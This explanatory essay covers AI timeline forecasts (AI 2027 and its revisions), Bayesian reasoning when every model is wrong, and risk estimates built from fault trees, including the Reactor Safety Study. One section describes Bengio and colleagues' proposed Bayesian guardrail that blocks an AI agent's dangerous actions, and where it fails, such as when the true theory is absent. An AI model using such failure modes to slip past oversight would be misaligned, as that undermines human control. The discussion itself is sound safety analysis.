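In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. They used a supporting model to forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's programming faster and more cheaply than the researcher.

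The simpler version of the model used *time horizons*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for *n* doublings is

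4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large *n* becomes, the total never passes 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym pointed this out in a long critique in June 2025. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach tasks that would take a person ten working years, the threshold one of the forecasters used for a superhuman coder. It leaves out the further speed-up the forecasters expected from AI-assisted research.

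| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 months | 234 months |

Reducing AI's starting ability by a factor of 60 billion delays the result by only eight months. More accurate measurements of current ability would not have fixed the forecast, because that input barely affects it. The full simulation was more sensitive to the input because it also included curves with constant doubling times. When someone entered a starting ability of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date stayed in 2026.

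The output depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15% it would do so after 30. The original simulation treated 10% as certain, even though METR had too few measurements to confirm it. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 available data points and found that they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, the horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

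The critique also ran the model backwards in time and found that its equation for AI-assisted research implied that such assistance made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated a gain of only 3% to 30%. For their preferred version of the model, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation didn't use it. They entered the date by hand and later explained that the curve had informed their judgement.

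### The authors' reply and a rebuilt model

The forecasters accepted several of the corrections and paid the physicist a $500 reward, but they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that an imperfect model was better than none, and that a model should include important factors even if nobody had data on them.

The forecasters argued that doublings may accelerate because long tasks may not need many skills that shorter ones don't. Someone who can manage a 100-year project could probably manage a 1,000-year one, but the step from one day to ten may be harder. The physicist doubted this, because an amateur can often finish a week's work by following tutorials, while a year's work tends to require experience. This disagreement is about the model's structure. According to the forecasters, someone who was sure that doublings don't accelerate by themselves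 should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

In December 2025 the group published a new model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. It moved full automation of coding three to five years later. The authors traced a five-year delay, from January 2027 to December 2031, to four changes:

| Change | Delay | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
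| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year | Inputs |
| Slower expected growth in computation and staff | about 1 year | Inputs |
| Smaller benefit from AI-assisted research before full automation | about 2 years | Mostly structure |
| Computation for experiments included as a separate need | about 1 year | Structure |

Structural changes account for about three of the five years. The old model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. The new model allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Part of the two-year change came from a programming mistake in the calculation.

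The revised model's forecast still depended on the shape of the time-horizon curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replaced his accelerating curve with a constant doubling time, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030.

That doubling time had also needed adjusting. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The drop could reflect an accelerating trend or a temporary boost, since developers had begun training their models much more heavily on practice tasks. Kokotajlo leaned towards the temporary boost, partly because progress had also sped up on benchmarks where nobody expected it to, so he thought growth would probably slow again.

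### Grading the predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's short-range predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they reported that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

The result depends on how the predictions are combined. The first figure came from averaging within categories, but averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors also graded their own predictions. They scored AI's speed-up of research as much smaller than they had predicted, partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date. The speed-up matters more than most of the other measures because the scenario's rapid progress depends on it.

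A forecaster's good record on technology may not extend to other subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including those about chatbots and the cost of large training runs, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not.

The group's timelines became shorter even though progress was slower than in the scenario. In December, Kokotajlo said his date was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April, he had moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Progress can be slower than in a scenario set in 2027 and still be faster than a forecast of 2029 implies.

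### Replacing the time horizon

In August 2026 the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. The group added two measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

The simplest uplift model assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. If *u* is the present uplift, the time remaining is

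5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo chose a value of two for *u*, from evidence that varied widely. An experiment by METR had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which was probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reported an average speed-up of four times, but people tend to overestimate such gains.

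| Present uplift | Time to full automation of coding | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04× | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2× | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4× | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

Unlike the curve that reached infinity after 45 months, this model is highly sensitive to measurements of what AI can do now, so better experiments could improve its forecast.

Kokotajlo became more confident because his estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all pointed to nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements, because he chose the inputs for all three estimates. The group acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting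 his.

### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the model was wrong again, this time predicting slower progress than occurred. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that they found scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that training computation had not started to grow faster, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

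Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's rough estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

All the authors now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

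For one of their new estimates, they kept the model and discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's figure. The median date in the remaining simulations is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 made the date later, because many of the remaining simulations had the right speed in November but had been accelerating too quickly. Filtering corrects the inputs but not the equations, so it will mislead if the equations are the reason so few simulations matched. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's ability to choose good research directions gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

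The authors considered whether new parameters or new equations could explain the miss, but reached no firm conclusion. A single result with a 4% chance would not normally justify rebuilding a model, especially when forecasters track many quantities. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The stronger reason to change the forecast is that this kind of speed-up makes later progress faster.

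Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the material its researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks forecasters should have adopted earlier dates months ago, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

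The writer Ramez Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real research is messier. Naam compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI could handle only much shorter tasks than the extrapolated time horizons implied. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. If Naam is right, correcting the starting horizon will not be enough, because the model needs a separate account of how benchmark scores relate to real work.

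The two sides largely draw on evidence from different companies. The argument for 2027 relies heavily on evidence from Anthropic, while Naam uses little of it because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

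## When the true model is not among the hypotheses

The AI forecasters who discarded every simulation that missed METR's figure could choose only among futures their equations could produce. Bayes' rule has the same limit, because it only redistributes probability among the hypotheses on a list. If the true one is missing, no amount of evidence will add it. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if its structure can't match the process that produced the data, whatever inputs its users choose.

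### A coin with two hypotheses

Suppose someone believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 50% of the time, and thinks the two equally probable. In fact it lands heads 80% of the time. They toss it 100 times and get 80 heads. The odds in favour of 50% over 40% are now

(0.5/0.4)⁸⁰ × (0.5/0.6)²⁰ ≈ 1.5 million to one

They are therefore almost certain that the coin is fair. But a fair coin lands heads 80 or more times in 100 flips only about once in 1.8 billion attempts. Bayes' rule rescales the final probabilities to sum to one, so they don't show how poorly both hypotheses fit the data.

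Evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero. But if they had given the 80% hypothesis even a one-in-a-million prior and split the rest equally, it would have ended up about 470 times as probable as the fair coin.

Some theorems show that Bayesian beliefs converge on the truth, but they assume that the prior already allows for it. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) add that people whose hypotheses leave out the truth won't notice the problem from within those hypotheses. Such people calculate that they have no chance of seeing data that would lead them astray.

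### Where belief settles

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to beliefs when every hypothesis is wrong. They settle on whichever one is closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution q and a hypothesis p, this is

D = Σ q(x) × ln[q(x)/p(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It measures how much evidence each observation provides, on average, for the truth over the hypothesis. After n observations, the probability of a hypothesis is roughly proportional to

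prior × e^(−n(D − D*))

where D* is the smallest divergence on the list. For the coin, D is 0.193 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.335 for the 40% one. The gap is 0.142 per toss, so after 100 tosses the odds are about e^14.2, or 1.5 million to one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much more flexible models.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the only hypotheses are a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour of one hypothesis. Later tosses can reverse those odds.

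The closest hypothesis can also lead to bad decisions. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example in which a bettor can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 unit, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays nothing. The bettor thinks the coin lands heads either 90% or 40% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. The 40% hypothesis is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.08 against 0.31. The bettor therefore ends up betting on tails and loses an average of 0.2 units per toss, when betting on heads would have won 0.2.

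Berk's theorem also assumes that the process generating the data is fixed. If people's choices affect what they observe, as the government's inflation policy did in Lucas's argument, the closest hypothesis can change with their behaviour. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that Berk's result helps to describe beliefs once behaviour has stabilized, but can't show whether behaviour will stabilize.

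### Checking a model from outside

The statistician George Box argued in 1976 that since all models are wrong, scientists should look for the errors that matter. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, quote his advice not to be "concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". Box's remedy, which Gelman and Shalizi develop, is to test a model's predictions without first needing a rival. A *posterior predictive check* has four steps:

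1. Fit the model to the data with Bayes' rule.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size.
3. Compare them with the real data on some feature that matters, such as the number of heads.
4. If the real data look very unusual, find out how they differ and rebuild the model.

For the coin with two hypotheses, nearly every simulation would use a fair coin, and almost none would produce 80 heads. That would be enough reason to reject the model, even for someone who had not yet thought of a biased coin.

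Whether a check reveals the problem depends on which feature of the data it examines. Suppose the tosses came out as 80 heads in a row followed by 20 tails, and the analyst now allows every possible bias. The fitted model predicts about 80 heads because it was fitted to that number, so counting heads won't reveal the problem. But it also predicts about 32 switches between heads and tails, and the tosses switched only once. Allowing every bias doesn't fix this, because the tosses are independent under every hypothesis.

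Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research by Gelman and co-authors on how income affects voting in the United States. The first model assumed that income had the same effect in every state, but graphs showed that the model didn't fit. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, they learned that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the new model didn't fit either, and they had to expand it again.

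With enough data, some check will reject almost any model in social science. Gelman and Shalizi accept this, and say the purpose of checking is to learn how a model fails, since everyone already knows it's false. That leaves a lot to judgement, including which failures are serious and what to build next. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman considers this philosophy underdeveloped.

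### The strict Bayesian reply

Some Bayesians think such checks are unnecessary. Gelman and Shalizi quote Mark Schervish, who wrote in a 1995 textbook that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". Schervish argued that analysts who are willing to consider a model outside their list should add it and update as usual. On this view, the check is informal updating over a larger set of models, because someone who sees 80 heads and starts to suspect a biased coin had always given that possibility some probability but left it out to keep the calculation simple.

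The choice of feature gives this reply some support. A fair coin produces every sequence of 100 tosses with the same probability, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a given sequence with 80 heads is no more surprising than any other. It looks suspicious only to someone who counts the heads, and the obvious reason to count them is that coins can be biased.

But we can detect some failures without having a rival hypothesis. Arbital's *Strictly confused* considers a coin that supposedly lands heads 90% of the time but produces a random-looking sequence. If 50 of 100 tosses are heads, the hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of about 10⁻⁵², compared with about 10⁻¹⁴ for a typical sequence from such a coin. The hypothesis has done far worse than it predicted it would, which is a reason to look for another.

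Gelman and Shalizi's main objection is that, in practice, nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. Adding a catch-all hypothesis of "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how probable it makes the data. Sober raised the same difficulty about unknown rivals to Newton's theory. The strict Bayesian may be right that a person with unlimited time and imagination would never need a predictive check. But real analysts can follow Schervish's advice only after they have thought of the missing model, and a check can prompt them to look for it.

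### Jaynes and the missing constraint

The physicist Edwin Jaynes was a committed Bayesian, but he valued failed predictions. His method, *maximum entropy*, chooses the probabilities p that maximize −Σ p ln p while agreeing with the known facts, called constraints. This spreads the probability as evenly as the constraints allow. For example, if the only known fact about a die is that its rolls average 4.5, the method gives the faces from one to six probabilities of about 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35%.

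Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, wrote that maximum-entropy estimates are the best available "whether or not the results agree with experiment". Evidence still matters, because Jaynes held that a failed prediction means the analyst has left out a constraint or a possibility, and that such failures are often how scientists learn something new. For example, if a die lands on three and four much less often than predicted, it may be slightly too long between those two faces.

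Jaynes's historical example was heat capacity, the energy needed to warm a substance by one degree. Nineteenth-century physics implied that a solid element should need about 25 joules per mole, but diamond at room temperature needs only about 6. In classical physics a vibrating atom can have any energy, and the average for each direction of vibration is kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Einstein proposed in 1907 that the energy comes only in multiples of hν, where ν is the frequency of the vibration and h is Planck's constant. The average is then

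hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

This average is much smaller than kT if the atoms vibrate fast, as they do in diamond. Both averages come from maximizing entropy for a given total energy, and they differ only in the list of possible energies. This fits Jaynes's view that the physics lies in listing a system's states correctly and the rest is statistical inference.

Critics object that the method assumes what it should explain, because it gives good answers only if the analyst already knows which facts and possibilities matter. Anyone who blames every failure on a missing constraint will also never find fault with the method. That is reasonable if the method is only a rule of inference, like the probability calculus. But the rule gave physicists little help in finding the right energies, although they had known for decades before Einstein's proposal that something was missing.

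### Dropping a prior after a surprise

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, wrote the decision to abandon a model into the rule for updating. The person has several possible priors, a probability for each of them, and a threshold:

1. Adopt the most probable prior and ignore the others.
2. When news arrives, check how probable the adopted prior made it.
3. If that probability is above the threshold, update the adopted prior with Bayes' rule.
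4. Otherwise, return to the full set of priors, use Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each, and adopt whichever is now the most probable, updated on the news.

Suppose an investor has two models of the stock market. In the calm model a crash has a 1% chance each year, and in the fragile model it has a 20% chance. The investor gives the calm model a probability of 90% and adopts it. After a crash, the revised probabilities are 31% for the calm model and 69% for the fragile one, but the investor looks at them only if the crash was improbable enough to cross the threshold.

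| Threshold | Model used after the crash | Chance of a crash next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Calm | 1% |
| 5% | Fragile | 20% |
| None (ordinary Bayesian) | Average of both | 14% |

The forecast depends heavily on the threshold, but the theory does not specify its value. Ortoleva shows that even a complete record of someone's choices would only narrow it to a range. If the investor drops the model after events with a 1% chance and keeps it after events with a 3% chance, the threshold could be anywhere in between.

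The result also depends on how the investor describes the news. A crash on a Monday in October is less probable than a crash, and any news described in enough detail would fall below the threshold. Ortoleva's rule is also limited for someone whose list leaves out the truth, because it can only switch to a prior already in the set.

Ortoleva mainly wanted to describe how people react to unexpected news, not to advise them. Some evidence suggests that people do change models. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that if the underlying process may have changed, people eventually replace their old view of the uncertainty with a completely different one.

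As advice, the rule has a known drawback. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a certain surprise has a 1% chance of happening and that, if it happens, a certain bank has a 20% chance of failing. A bookmaker knows that after the surprise the forecaster will switch to a model in which the bank has a 70% chance of failing. The bookmaker pays the forecaster $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the bank fails, with the $20 refunded if there is no surprise. The forecaster also pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $50 if the surprise happens. Both prices are fair by the forecaster's probabilities.

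If there is no surprise, the bookmaker keeps the 50 cents. If there is one, the bookmaker sells the first ticket back for $70, pays out $50 on the other, and is again 50 cents ahead. Bets that guarantee a loss are called a Dutch book. The loss here is the 1% chance of the surprise times the $50 change in the ticket's price, so it is small if surprises are rare. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves more generally that people who almost always follow Bayes' rule and occasionally change models are open only to small Dutch books. That risk seems acceptable in exchange for being able to abandon a bad model.

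### Choosing when every listed model may be wrong

It is also possible to keep a doubtful model and change the decision rule. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from engineering in which the chooser imagines an opponent who can distort the model's probabilities. Larger distortions carry a larger penalty. The value of an act is

V = min over p of [E_p(u) + λ × R(p, q)]

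where q is the reference model, p is any other distribution, E_p(u) is the act's expected utility under p, and R is the divergence of p from q. A small λ makes distortion cheap, so it represents a strong fear that the model is wrong. If λ is infinite, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

Lanzani's bettor, who had settled on the 40% hypothesis, shows how the rule works. These are the results for a bet on tails:

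| λ | Chance of heads in the worst case | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 40% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 2.47 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 83% | −0.27 |

Below 2.47 the bettor does not bet and avoids the loss of 0.2 per toss. But if the coin landed heads 40% of the time, the bettor would miss a gain of 0.2 by not betting.

The rule changes how decisions are made rather than correcting an input, because the distortion depends on the act. It can resemble a corrected input for this bet, whose value is zero at the λ where the worst-case chance of heads matches the true 60%. For a bet on heads, though, the imagined opponent would make heads less likely, and no single corrected probability would produce both valuations. People who prefer bets with known odds, as in Ellsberg's experiments, show similar caution.

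Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the rule to a list of models. They separate uncertainty about which listed model is best from the fear that none of them is correct, and they derive the rule from axioms, which are basic conditions on a person's preferences. The extended rule considers every distribution and penalizes each by its distance from the nearest listed model. If the penalty for any distance is infinite, the rule judges each act by the listed model under which it does worst, which assumes that one of the listed models is correct.

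In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent use one penalty for doubts about each model and another for doubts about the prior over models. They suggest varying both penalties to see which errors would do the most damage. This is probably the most practical use of these rules, because it doesn't require knowing the right λ.

Lanzani lets the data set the penalty. The bettor compares how well the best listed model explains past tosses with how well the best unlisted distribution does. The average difference per toss is the misfit, and λ is a constant c divided by it. Fear therefore grows if the models keep failing and fades if they work. In the long run the misfit is 0.081 when the true chance of heads is 60%, so the bettor stays out if c is below 0.2. The long-run winnings per toss under each rule are:

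| True chance of heads | Ordinary Bayesian | Worst listed model | Lanzani's rule, c below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (not listed) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% (listed) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90% (listed) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, some value of c makes the rule nearly as good as the safe option whatever the truth is, and nearly optimal if a listed model is close to correct. But the right value differs from one problem to another, so the rule replaces the problem of choosing λ with that of choosing c.

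The rule can also lead to cycles. A central bank might follow a cautious policy, find that its models explain the results well, become more confident and try a more aggressive policy. When the models fail to explain the results of the aggressive policy, the bank goes back to being cautious.

### Hindsight and overfitting

People who rebuild a model after a failure already know what it has to explain, so they can easily make it fit too well. After 100 tosses of the coin, someone could propose that it was bound to produce that sequence and will now repeat it. The new hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, while the 80% hypothesis gives them about 2 × 10⁻²², so a comparison of fit alone would overwhelmingly favour the new one.

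One protection is to test the model on *held-out data*, which analysts don't use to build it. If the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, each new toss has only a 68% chance of matching the repeating sequence, so the hypothesis will probably fail within a few tosses. The protection weakens if analysts keep revising the model until it passes, because they are then fitting it to the held-out data too. It also fails if those data lack the kind of event that matters. Mortgage analysts could have held out half of their default records, but both halves would have come from years of rising house prices.

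Another protection is to penalize complexity. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed in the 1970s that a model's score should be −2 ln L + 2k, where L is the highest probability it can give the data and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower is better. Suppose that 41 of the 50 odd-numbered tosses were heads and 39 of the 50 even-numbered ones:

| Model | Parameters | −2 ln L | Score |
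|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 138.6 | 138.6 |
| One adjustable bias | 1 | 100.1 | 102.1 |
| Separate biases for odd and even tosses | 2 | 99.8 | 103.8 |

The third model fits slightly better than the second, but not by enough to justify another parameter.

A prior chosen before seeing the data can do the same job. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 100 tosses, and for each one there is a hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce it. If these hypotheses together get the same prior as the 80% hypothesis, each gets a minute fraction of it, and the 80% hypothesis wins by about 235 million to one. Someone who sees the tosses first, then invents the hypothesis that matches them and gives it a prior of 1%, avoids that penalty. This is a serious problem for the strict Bayesian who adds hypotheses as they come to mind, because a prior chosen after the data can make almost any of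 them win.

### Bayesian safety bounds for AI

Some proposals for controlling AI depend on the true model being among the hypotheses. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an AI's action if it might be too dangerous. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which theory that is, but an action is safe enough if even the most pessimistic member thinks so.

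To exclude absurd theories, the guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it, and uses the highest chance of harm that any of the kept theories implies. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set. While it is in the set, the calculated risk is never lower than the real one.

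A lower prior for the truth requires more caution. If the prior is one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁸, so the guardrail must account for extremely improbable theories. If the prior is zero, no α works. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data from a fixed source, belief still settles on the theories closest to the truth, as in Berk's theorem. But the theory closest overall can still badly underestimate a rare harm.

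The guardrail was tested in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and an explosion ends the game if a reward is too high. With a large α, the guardrail allowed many explosions. With a very small α, it prevented most of them but blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at that risk would lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

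The agent started with all 1,024 possible reward patterns among its hypotheses, so the test couldn't show what happens when the true one is missing. Bengio and colleagues name partial theories as an open problem. A theory that covers only what matters for one decision might remove the need for a complete and correct model of the world.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, develops a related idea. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set that is worst for it. One hypothesis might say that every even-numbered toss lands heads and leave the odd-numbered tosses unspecified. An agent could learn this and benefit from it even if the odd-numbered tosses followed a pattern too complicated for any hypothesis on its list. The agent doesn't need a complete description of the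 world, but its list still has to include a partial one that is true and useful.

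## Risk estimates built by multiplying steps

Engineers who list the ways a machine can fail may leave out the most important one. They need such lists because disasters in a new kind of reactor or spacecraft are too rare for them to estimate the probability from past cases. Instead, they break the disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Forecasters have applied the same method to elections and to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

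### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches forward in time, depending on whether each safeguard works. A *fault tree* starts with a failure and works back to its causes, which are joined by gates. At an AND gate, every cause below must occur, so their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

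The historian Thomas Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, illustrates event trees and fault trees with a parachute jump. The event tree branches on whether the main parachute opens and, if not, whether the reserve does. The fault tree shows how the reserve could fail. It could tangle, or stay in its pack because the rip cord breaks *and* the automatic release fails. The release fails if its altimeter malfunctions *or* its battery is dead.

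Suppose that the altimeter, the battery and the rip cord each fail on 1% of jumps. The release then fails on about 2%, and the reserve stays in its pack on about 0.02%. If the reserve also tangles on 0.1% of jumps, it fails on about 0.12% in total. If the main parachute fails on 0.1%, both parachutes fail on about 1.2 jumps in a million.

That figure could be badly wrong even if every failure rate came from good records:

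| What the tree left out | Deaths per million jumps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 |
| A missing path: jumpers collide once in 100,000 jumps | 11 |
| A shared cause: damp ruins both parachutes once in 10,000 jumps | 101 |
| A condition: the reserve tangles 5% of the time *after the main parachute has failed* | 50 |

The last row matters because each probability in the product has to be estimated for cases where the earlier failures have already happened. A jumper whose main parachute has failed may be spinning, so the reserve's failure rate on ordinary jumps is the wrong number to use. A shared cause, like the flooded room in the two-pump example, can also make a second failure more likely after the first.

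All three omissions make the jump look safer than it is, but trees can also exaggerate danger. Operators sometimes improvise repairs that no analyst thought of, and a tree that omits those repairs will count some harmless incidents as disasters.

Reactor analysts face a less obvious form of the conditioning problem. They often estimate the frequency of core damage by multiplying the rate of *initiating events*, such as equipment failures or storms, by the fraction of time that the safety systems are unavailable. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, show that this generally leaves out the covariance between the two.

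Suppose a plant has one initiating event every ten years on average, and its safety systems are down 1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives one accident in 1,000 years. But if initiating events are five times as frequent while the systems are down, perhaps because maintenance crews are disturbing the equipment, the true rate is one in 200 years.

Wortman and colleagues conclude that the usual calculation underestimates risk and that regulators should stop relying on it. Their argument that the calculation omits a covariance term is convincing, but whether that term is positive or negative depends on the plant. If operators take safety systems out of service only in quiet periods, the covariance is negative and the usual calculation overestimates risk.

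### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1953, General Electric, which ran the American government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, considered calculating the probability of a disaster from a chain of small failures. According to a 2016 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the company soon found that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields.

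Some later calculations gave absurdly low results. General Electric estimated that a reactor had less than a one in 400 trillion chance of failing to shut down when it needed to. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, called the figure "nonsense". As Wellock recounts, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled all the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, and adding more relays of the same kind would not have helped.

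In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger attempt. Nearly 60 experts worked on the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which combined event trees with fault trees for the first time. The NRC, which had taken over the commission's regulatory work, published the final version in October 1975.

Many in the industry believed a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The study's 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, and the final version put it at one in 20,000. The study also found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which had worried regulators most.

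The public heard a more reassuring message. The executive summary compared the risk from reactors with the risks from air crashes, hurricanes and meteors, and the accompanying press release put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. The other risks in these comparisons were well measured, but the reactor risk depended on many uncertain estimates.

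### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Its reasons included sparse data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a shared cause, which the study had been unable to do. The group still considered fault trees and event trees the best tool available, given adequate data.

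The NRC accepted the review in a policy statement in January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using parts of the study backed by adequate data, and it supported wider use of the method. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support. In reply to a letter a few days later, the NRC said it accepted Lewis's findings but had not withdrawn support for the study.

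On March 28, two months after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump that circulated cooling water failed, and a maintenance mistake had disabled the backup pumps. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting coolant escape, while the control panel indicated it was closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and shut down pumps that the core needed.

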